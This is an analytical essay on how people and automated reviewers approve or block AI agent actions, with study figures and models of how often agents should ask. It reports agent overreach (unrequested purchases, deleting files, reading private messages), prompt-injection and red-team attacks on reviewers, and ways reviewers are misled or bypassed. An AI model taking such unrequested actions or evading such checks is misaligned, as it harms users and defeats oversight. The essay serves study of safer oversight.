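Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request, which approval rates can't show. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, where they worked in a specially built environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what behavior. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place.

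The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer blocked 89%. The published totals are enough to calculate how often the two agreed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check on the reviewer. They stopped six of the 116 commands it allowed, so using both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. If the testers' successes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would probably have stopped about 16 of the 116.

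The testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Habituation could explain this decline, and so could discounting, since every earlier request in the session had been harmless. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest and were less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the study chose when to present the dangerous command, or how many testers had seen 50 requests by then.

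Fatigue that built up during the session can explain only part of the poor result, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Some may already have been in the habit of approving requests at work, and others may have seen no reason to protect a test environment that contained nothing of theirs. People working on their own projects could be more careful because they have more to lose. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more attentive than usual.

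Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated reviewer blocked in this study. Comparing the two requires those numbers, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier measurements, the automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own employees. Indiscriminate blocking is therefore unlikely to explain the 89%, although the two figures come from different tests and different versions of the product.

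Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the test when it announced that automated review would become the default for many customers. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for minor flaws in the study to explain, but the 13.6% could be very different with other testers, commands or instructions. It also doesn't represent the best people can do. Anthropic wrote in its earlier post that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully.

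Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded each one for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Because all of these sessions had been flagged, the percentages don't show how often agents cause harm in general. Users also chose their own mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves will use manual approval for the work in which serious harm is most likely.

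### A study in which overreach was common

People stopped far more unwanted actions in a study where such actions came up often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took or proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

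Yan compared three ways of handling permissions. In one group, participants approved or denied every action. In another, a model had reviewed the actions in advance, letting eight go ahead and leaving ten to the participant. In the third, participants first wrote rules for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information), choosing for each whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

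| | Participants | Requests per participant | Overreach blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The group that decided on every action approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreach, and spent about eight seconds on each action. Their detection rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. The rare-target effect predicts a gap in this direction, because seven of the 18 requests involved overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of harmless ones. But Yan's participants also read plain-language descriptions and were told that their job was to supervise the assistant, two differences that could explain much of the gap.

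An approval in this study wasn't always a mistake, because overreach is not necessarily harmful. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. Only 21% let it announce their trip publicly. Yan had also asked participants beforehand how an assistant should handle similar situations. In the group with rules, 56 requests involved overreach of a kind the participant had said the assistant should never do on its own initiative, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or they may not have thought about the request for long.

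The results for model review bear on whether people respond better to fewer, more precise requests. The model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, so the 53.9% reflects human decisions. It removed eight necessary actions, which raised the precision of the requests from 39% (seven of 18) to 70% (seven of ten). If people discount unreliable requests, this should have made them more willing to deny overreach, but they approved 46% of it, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The difference may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the higher precision helped, perhaps because ten requests are too few for someone to learn that most should be denied.

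### Why rules that said "ask" led to more approvals

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that this group blocked 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action (confidence interval 8 to 32). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

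The rules let little overreach through directly. Of the 140 rules participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". The "allow" rules let 15 overreach actions run, and the "never" rules blocked 31. The other 199 went to participants as requests, and they approved 133 (67%). Their approval rate was higher than the other two groups' for each of the seven actions.

The rules changed who saw the requests, which may explain only part of the difference. A participant who never wants an assistant to read private messages can set a rule against it and won't see that request. The people who still see it have chosen "ask," so they may be more open to the action. But in total, 148 of the 245 overreach actions (60%) went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. If the rules had only applied in advance the decisions people would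 have made anyway, the two percentages should have been about the same.

The way people entered the study doesn't explain the difference either. Yan assigned the first participants at random, then recruited more people for the group with rules because it was too small. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap was larger, at 25 percentage points, though only 16 of them had written rules.

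Yan can't establish why the participants with rules approved more. They may have felt that writing the rules had already protected them, or taken each request as a sign that the assistant was following instructions and could be trusted. Testing either explanation would require asking participants for their reasons or varying what they are told about how their rules work. Their reported sense of control doesn't help explain the difference, because it was the same in all three groups.

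Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask" and 10 chose "never." Many apparently chose "ask" because it seemed cautious. Both of the actions that involved private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the assistant's tasks. The participants who chose "ask" didn't know what would come up that day, so it was reasonable to postpone the decision, but they then had to make it in the middle of a task, with the assistant's proposal on the screen.

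The session took about 11 minutes and involved no real money, messages or files. Participants had little to lose from an unwanted purchase, which may have made them more willing to approve requests in all three groups. The comparison between the groups is more informative than any detection rate alone.

### Checking work that looks right

People can also review an agent's work and miss what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained an error that made the standard checks fail, with a comment explaining what had gone wrong. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks didn't catch. Participants had to get the code through the checks before handing it in, but they were warned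 in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing with canceled charges would reveal the error. A participant could find it by reading the code closely or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

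Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The table shows how far they got.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the standard checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so laziness is a poor explanation for the misses. The largest share of the misses came from generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In five cases, participants had evidence of the defect on their screens and didn't recognize it.

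In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed or failed to fix the defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners, but these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Microsoft researchers had little success with one obvious remedy, showing people more of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and records its steps in a detailed log. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants supervised the agent as it worked on three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual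 passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none arrived at the right answer.

Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried shorter summaries of finished runs. People spotted 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers tested each format on different tasks, so some of this difference may reflect how hard the errors were to find. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible sequence of steps without revealing that the agent carried out one of them badly.

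In the last study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log and compared this interface with the original one. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The detailed results imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct ones. They caught errors faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old interface.

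Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to this false confidence. The interface showed a check mark whenever the agent claimed to have met a requirement, even if the claim was wrong. A study with 12 people could easily miss a modest improvement in accuracy, so better displays may still help. These participants also knew they had to judge whether the answer was right, and they spent nearly four minutes on each one, which someone who faces dozens of approval requests a day can't do for every request.

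### How scrutiny changes with experience

Practitioners' accounts suggest that many become less careful as they get used to an agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about how they handle approval requests and could choose more than one answer. 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar.

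These figures probably understate the problem. The researchers recruited people through professional contacts and social media, and those who volunteer for a survey about permissions may care more about them than most users do. People can also overestimate how careful they are, as the confident programmers in the silent-defect study did.

Practitioners say they pay closer attention to some kinds of requests than others, much as doctors override fewer allergy alerts when a patient has a history of anaphylaxis. In the survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention as long as dangerous requests look dangerous, but it doesn't protect against the malicious build command described by Zhong and colleagues, which looks routine.

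An obvious mistake by the agent can make people more careful again, though perhaps not for long. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success seems to have been enough to restore their trust in the agent.

The evidence for such a rapid decline is weak. The one in 11 comes from only six people, and the defects varied in difficulty, with success rates ranging from 8% to 75% across tasks. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. However, participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure. If their extra vigilance had simply worn off, they should have returned to roughly that level instead of falling to 9%. Something else about those six people or their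 tasks probably contributed, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

Learning about their own mistakes may have had a more lasting effect. Halfway through the study, participants saw the results for their first three tasks. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before seeing them and 51% afterward. They did extra checks about equally often in both halves, but recognized the defect more often in the second. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since every participant got the feedback. Someone who approves an agent's actions at work rarely gets such a report, and may never learn that a harmful action went through.

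Experienced users may also stop approving each action in advance and instead watch the agent, stepping in when it goes wrong. Anthropic has found that experienced Claude Code users let more of its actions run automatically than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. Salerno and colleagues found similar habits among the 107 practitioners they surveyed, of whom 69% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, 52% said they check the result at the end, and 40% said they let it run with little monitoring.

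Users who interrupt an agent more often aren't necessarily supervising it more closely. A user who is asked to approve every action can correct the agent by denying a request, while someone who has turned requests off has to interrupt it. Experienced users may also give the agent longer and harder tasks, in which more can go wrong. Interrupting an agent that is heading in the wrong direction works well if the user can undo what it has done so far, but it is too late once the agent has deleted the only copy of a file or sent a password to a stranger.

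## Letting rules and automated reviewers answer most requests

An AI agent doesn't have to ask a person about every action that could do harm. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions that OpenAI's Codex took inside the company. Of these, 9,280 ran in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a program can reach. With manual approval, users would have had to review the other 720. Instead, a second model reviewed them and approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

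### Sandboxes

By default, the Codex sandbox lets the agent change most files in the user's project and read most files elsewhere on the computer, but blocks network access, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*. The agent needs broad reading access because the tools that build a program depend on files outside the project. The files it can read can include passwords, but the network block prevents it from uploading them directly. The block also means the agent has to ask permission to download a missing component.

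A sandbox limits what an action can reach while it runs, but the action may still do harm later. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent could tamper with a program in the project that the user later runs outside the sandbox.

The sandbox may also fail to start. GitLab, whose platform runs agents on software projects, says that its agents then work without a sandbox by default and leave only a warning in the log. This passive alert is easy to miss when the agent finishes its task normally. Since version 19.6, administrators have been able to make the task fail instead.

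### Standing rules, and how users weaken them

Users can also set rules in advance that allow an action, forbid it or require the agent to ask. A narrow rule might allow only the command that runs a project's tests, while a rule that allows any command starting with "python" is close to blanket approval.

Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have broad rules for programs such as Python, in addition to those who turn permission checks off altogether. If these are percentages of all active command-line users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who had written a rule for shell commands had written a very broad one. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

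OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed the command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

Such rules tend to accumulate. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products and found that only two offered any way to narrow permissions that had grown too wide. Clicking "always allow" saves a user some interruptions, but nothing prompts her to withdraw the permission when the task is over.

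### Approving a plan or a finished change

One decision about a plan can replace many decisions about its steps. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores the project and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the project until the user approves the plan. The user reviews the plan while she is already thinking about the task, which may help explain why users reject plans far more often than individual commands.

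But a plan can't cover everything the agent will discover once it starts work, so a user who approves one in Claude Code also chooses whether to check each edit herself or have a second model do the checking. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents look for ambiguities in a task and ask about them during planning, so that fewer questions come up halfway through.

Teams can also approve or reject an agent's work at the end, when the finished code is about to join the main version of a program. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes a tool that approves routine changes under a policy the team has written and sends specified kinds of changes to a person. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run it in a mode that only observes. This resembles the silent trials Saiyed and colleagues recommended for new drug alerts, and lets a team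 find bad approvals before they take effect.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, a second model reviews Claude Code's actions in the user's place. Anthropic introduced it as an optional preview in March 2026, when Claude Code still asked by default before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August the company made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283, for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

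Users who had already chosen another default can keep it. Organizations with Anthropic's settings for American health privacy law still start in manual mode, as do scripted runs, where there may be nobody to answer requests. In scripted runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged approval in advance.

Each action in auto mode goes through the same steps:

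1. Claude Code checks the action against the user's rules, which settle most cases they match. It sets aside any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions such as protected settings files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, including most shell commands and network requests.
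4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the task.

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions the agent has taken or proposed, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to allow something dangerous. It also doesn't normally read the results of earlier actions, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker could plant instructions there. Anthropic acknowledges that this has a drawback. If the agent asks to cancel a job with a particular number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

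Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the reviewer worse at detecting overreach. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as deleting cloud files in bulk, sending sensitive data outside the organization, disabling security checks and changing systems that other people use. A user can clear many of these blocks, but only by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous. "Clean up my branches", for instance, doesn't authorize deleting copies of the code on a shared server.

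A user can also add a limit by typing something like "don't push", which the reviewer treats as a ban on uploading code. The reviewer rereads the conversation each time instead of storing the limit as a rule, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts asking the user for approval, and it returns to auto mode once the user approves an action. If the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of the reviewer blocking three given harmless actions in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore point to a shared cause. The agent may be persisting with something dangerous, but Anthropic says the usual reason is that the reviewer lacks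 information about the user's systems, so many of the requests that reach the user this way may be harmless too.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic's March tests measured two stages of review. A quick check blocks when in doubt, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick check blocked. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees and missed 6.6% of the overreach in a separate test set. Adding the slower check cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

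The 17% comes from 52 real cases, or about nine misses, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since changed the reviewing model, so the current rates may be different.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, the user might have approved a similar action earlier without meaning to approve this one.

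The share of blocks that are correct still depends on the base rate of harmful actions. Suppose 100 of 100,000 reviewed actions are harmful. At the March error rates, the reviewer would block 83 of them along with about 400 harmless ones, a precision of 17%. If every block became an approval request, the user would again face mostly false alerts. Auto mode instead sends the block back to the agent, so a false block usually leads the agent to try again without interrupting the user.

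In a harder test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran simulated attacks on auto mode, and the reviewer missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it missed 7%. Those figures include attacks Anthropic had already seen. On a set Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had also missed 12% of this set, the new one would have missed just under 8%. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

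### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's reviewer checks only actions that need to leave the sandbox or otherwise require approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it reads more than Anthropic's does and can look up missing facts.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the agent's messages | No | Yes, but not its hidden reasoning |
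| Reads results of earlier actions | Not normally | Yes |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| At the limit | Asks the user about actions | Ends the agent's turn |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of ordinary actions | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

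The error rates in the last two rows don't show which reviewer is better. OpenAI's 0.9% covers only the small share of actions that leave the sandbox, and rests on the assumption that users were right to approve them. OpenAI's miss rate comes from invented cases, which may be easier to recognize than real ones. Trębacz and colleagues also found in tests that people and other models could mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

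A study that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs tested both products against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded, while 5.8% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. This gap reflects the underlying models more than the reviewers. Even with permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded on average, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Auto-review made a larger measurable difference, since 19% of attacks succeeded when the OpenAI model had full access.

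*Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default. OpenAI's configuration for its own use, described in *Running Codex safely*, turns on Auto-review but also requires the sandbox.

### Predicting what the user would choose

Another approach is to learn each user's preferences and answer requests as she would. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with tools such as a travel booking service. The researchers then built a model that predicts a person's decisions from her earlier choices and those of similar people.

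The model was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% when it made only the predictions it was confident about. Without the person's earlier choices, its accuracy was 66.9%, so knowing them clearly helped. The reported precision and recall (sensitivity) imply that participants agreed to share in about 70% of the decisions, assuming the model treated sharing as the positive answer. If so, the model without the earlier choices may have been no more accurate than always predicting "share".

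Accurate predictions of people's choices can also reproduce their mistakes. Participants agreed to share 38% of the data they had judged unnecessary for the task. A model that learns from such choices will repeat them on the user's behalf, much as a filter trained on doctors' overrides could hide warnings the doctors should have heeded.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Among the flagged sessions Anthropic compared, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%), which seems to show that automated review prevents harm. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

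But the comparison wasn't randomized, since users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also mislead, because the share containing serious harm depends on how many sessions the safety system flags. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode contained serious harm, and the system flagged all of them. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the share with serious harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. A randomized trial would assign users to a mode by chance and count serious harm across all their sessions, whether flagged or not.

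### Errors that no person sees

A common objection to automated review is that it hides mistakes from the user. A user who approves a bad command has at least had it on her screen, and may remember it when something breaks. If an automated reviewer allows the command, she may never learn that it ran. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, so she can find wrong blocks, but she has no similar list for finding wrong approvals. She will therefore complain mostly about wrong blocks, which could push developers to make the reviewer more lenient. Many users also share the same reviewer, so if it misses one kind of bad command, all of them can be affected.

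Wang and colleagues argue that no model can replace the user's judgment. A user who asks an agent to fix a bug may not have said whether it can restart a shared server, and even a perfect reviewer can't look up a preference the user never expressed. Anthropic's misses support this argument, since most involved a mistake about consent.

Their evidence from industry is weaker. They found that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 products used a model to check actions against the user's intent, and they took this as a sign that developers had learned to rely on people. But they name Claude Code and Codex among current products, and the companies that make them had both released automated reviewers by the end of that month.

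The main reply to the objection is that tired users miss more. In Anthropic's study, paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, while the reviewer allowed 11%. Showing users a command does little to protect them if they don't notice what is wrong with it. In the example with 100 harmful actions, the reviewer would miss 17. A user who caught harmful actions at the testers' rate would miss 86 and would have to answer 100,000 requests. To do better than the reviewer, she would have to stop more than 83 of the 100.

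A person might be able to read every request carefully if only a short list of actions required her approval. Ask rules generally still produce a request in auto mode, so she can use them to keep the decisions where her own knowledge matters most, such as whether to change a live database, and leave routine ones to the automated reviewer.

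## How often an agent should ask

An approval request takes a person's time and may reduce the attention she gives to the next request. These effects need separate calculations. The first assumes that people always judge correctly and identifies the checks that save more time than they take. The second allows for mistakes and estimates how many harmful actions people stop.

### When a check saves time

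In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When something went wrong, people usually checked whether the result was right, diagnosed the mistake by going through the agent's steps from the beginning, told the agent what to correct, and waited while it redid everything from that point. One participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself," but seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, since an early mistake could spoil the whole run.

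The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time a task will take. If every step takes equally long to review and redo, it is:

T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + the sum, for each step m from i + 1 to j, of Q(m) × [(m − i) × g + f + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

Suppose the user has confirmed the first i steps, and the next check comes after step j. Confirming takes time c. P is the probability that all the steps since the last check are right, and V(j) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task once the user has confirmed step j. Q(m) is the probability that the first mistake is at step m. If it is, the user spends time g reviewing each step up to the mistake and time f explaining the correction, and the agent spends time r redoing each step from m to j. The task then continues from step m − 1, because the agent could get step m wrong again.

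Dynamic programming finds the best schedule by working backward from the last step and reusing each answer in the next calculation. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose success rates are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, reviewing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. They leave out f, the time spent explaining a correction, because the user has to explain it no matter when she finds the mistake.

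Suppose the user has confirmed four steps, so the only possible check comes after the fifth and takes one unit. There is a 15% chance of a mistake, which adds one unit of review, one of redoing and another attempt. V(4), the expected number of units remaining, is therefore 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), or about 1.5. With three steps confirmed, the calculation uses the V(4) just found to compare checking after step 4 with checking after step 5, and it continues this way back to the start.

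Solving the formula gives a schedule with checks after steps 2 and 5. If the user finds at the first check that step 2 was wrong, the agent should redo it and check again after step 3. The schedule has an expected total of 7.5 units of checking and repair, compared with 9.0 for a check after every step and 9.7 for a single check at the end. The early check is worthwhile because the first two steps are the least reliable and a mistake in either spoils everything that follows.

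Zhou and colleagues tested such schedules with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person did every task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with the model's intermediate checks. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

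The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. It comes from 144 pairs of trials, which matches the number in which the researchers planted a mistake. At the success rates they assumed, the agent would finish about a third of the tasks without a mistake, and extra checks can only add time to those. The number of checks also seems to matter more than their exact placement. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than checking at random steps, as long as the number of checks was about right.

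### What the time model leaves out

The model schedules fewer checks as the agent becomes more reliable. In a simulated task of 16 steps, it put a check after nearly every step when the success rate per step was 70% or lower, and only one, at the end, when the rate was 99%. Even at 99%, the agent would make at least one mistake in about 15% of such tasks. Finding a bad image edit at the end wastes a few minutes, but a final check is too late if the agent has emailed a private document to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model accounts only for time, and they suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

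Another assumption of the model is that a user who looks for a mistake will find it. In the researchers' own first study, participants missed an existing error in five of the 40 trials, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most silent defects. A check that misses a mistake wastes a little time and also leaves the user believing that all the steps so far are right, so if the final result looks wrong, she will search for the cause in the wrong place.

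A user who runs several agents at once has to divide her attention among them. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that lack a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. Each agent can search old records, ask the manager or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with other work can be better off asking earlier, because the manager can reply while it continues. The researchers also prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately can always pick the best question to answer next. In their simulations, a method that considers agents in pairs cut costs by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. But this model also assumes that the person's answers are always correct, which is a poor assumption when she has already approved dozens of commands.

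### How many harmful actions people stop

Suppose an agent takes N actions, of which h are harmful. Let s be the share of harmful actions that trigger an approval request, k the total number of requests, and d(k) the average detection rate over those k requests. Then:

harmful actions stopped = h × s × d(k)

An agent that asks about everything makes N requests, and s is 1, so the user stops h × d(N) harmful actions. Asking selectively stops more only if:

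s × d(k) > d(N)

The number of harmful actions cancels out. It affects how much good the requests do, but not which policy stops more.

The detection rate is the hardest quantity to fill in. Anthropic's paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A simple assumption is that the rate is 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% from then on, although the real decline was presumably more gradual. The calculation needs four more assumptions:

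- Harmful actions are equally likely at any point in the session.
- They all do the same amount of damage.
- An agent that is refused doesn't find another way to do the same harm.
- Detection depends only on how many requests came before, so ten carefully chosen requests get the same attention as the first ten of 200.

Suppose a session has 200 actions, two of them harmful. If the agent asks about every action, the reviewer's average detection rate is (50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) ÷ 200, or 8%. The agent could instead make only ten requests, chosen well enough to include 80% of harmful actions on average.

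| | Asks about all 200 actions | Asks about 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions among the requests | 2 | 1.6 |
| Average detection rate | 8% | 17% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Harmful actions approved or never shown | 1.84 | 1.73 |

Asking selectively stops more harmful actions as long as the requests include more than about 47% of them (8% ÷ 17%). That threshold is low, and the selective agent's user stops about 70% more harmful actions while answering a twentieth as many requests. With either agent, though, over 80% of harmful actions go ahead unless another safeguard, such as a sandbox or an automated reviewer, prevents them. Even if the ten requests always included both harmful actions, the user would stop an average of only 0.34 of them.

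Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of requests, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25 and the reviewer saw all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. The best policy sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

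Turan acknowledges assuming the shape of this decline rather than measuring it. The 64% is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. An agent whose harmful actions are rare could ask far less often. In a second simulation, which is more relevant to security, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. When the agent asked about 88% of routine actions, the tired reviewer approved the malicious one 40% of the time. When it asked about 26%, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

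### What a higher detection rate would change

The group in Yan's study that decided on every action blocked about 60% of overreach. If people's detection rate stayed at 60% no matter how many requests they got, the user in the example would stop 0.96 harmful actions with ten requests and 1.2 with 200. Raising the detection rate from 17% to 60% therefore helps far more than cutting requests from 200 to ten did in the first calculation.

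The comparison also reverses when attention doesn't decline. Asking about everything then stops more harm, because selection always misses some. The selective agent would do better only if the average detection rate over 200 requests fell below 48% (0.8 × 60%). Yan's participants answered 18 requests in a single sitting, so the study doesn't show whether they could have sustained a 60% detection rate over 200.

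We also can't combine Yan's results with Anthropic's to find out. Anthropic's testers were already at 17% early in their sessions, so we can't treat the two results as points on one curve that falls from 60% at 18 requests to something much lower at 50. Averaging the two rates wouldn't describe either group, because the studies used different people, different kinds of request and very different proportions of unwanted actions, and overreach is not always harmful.

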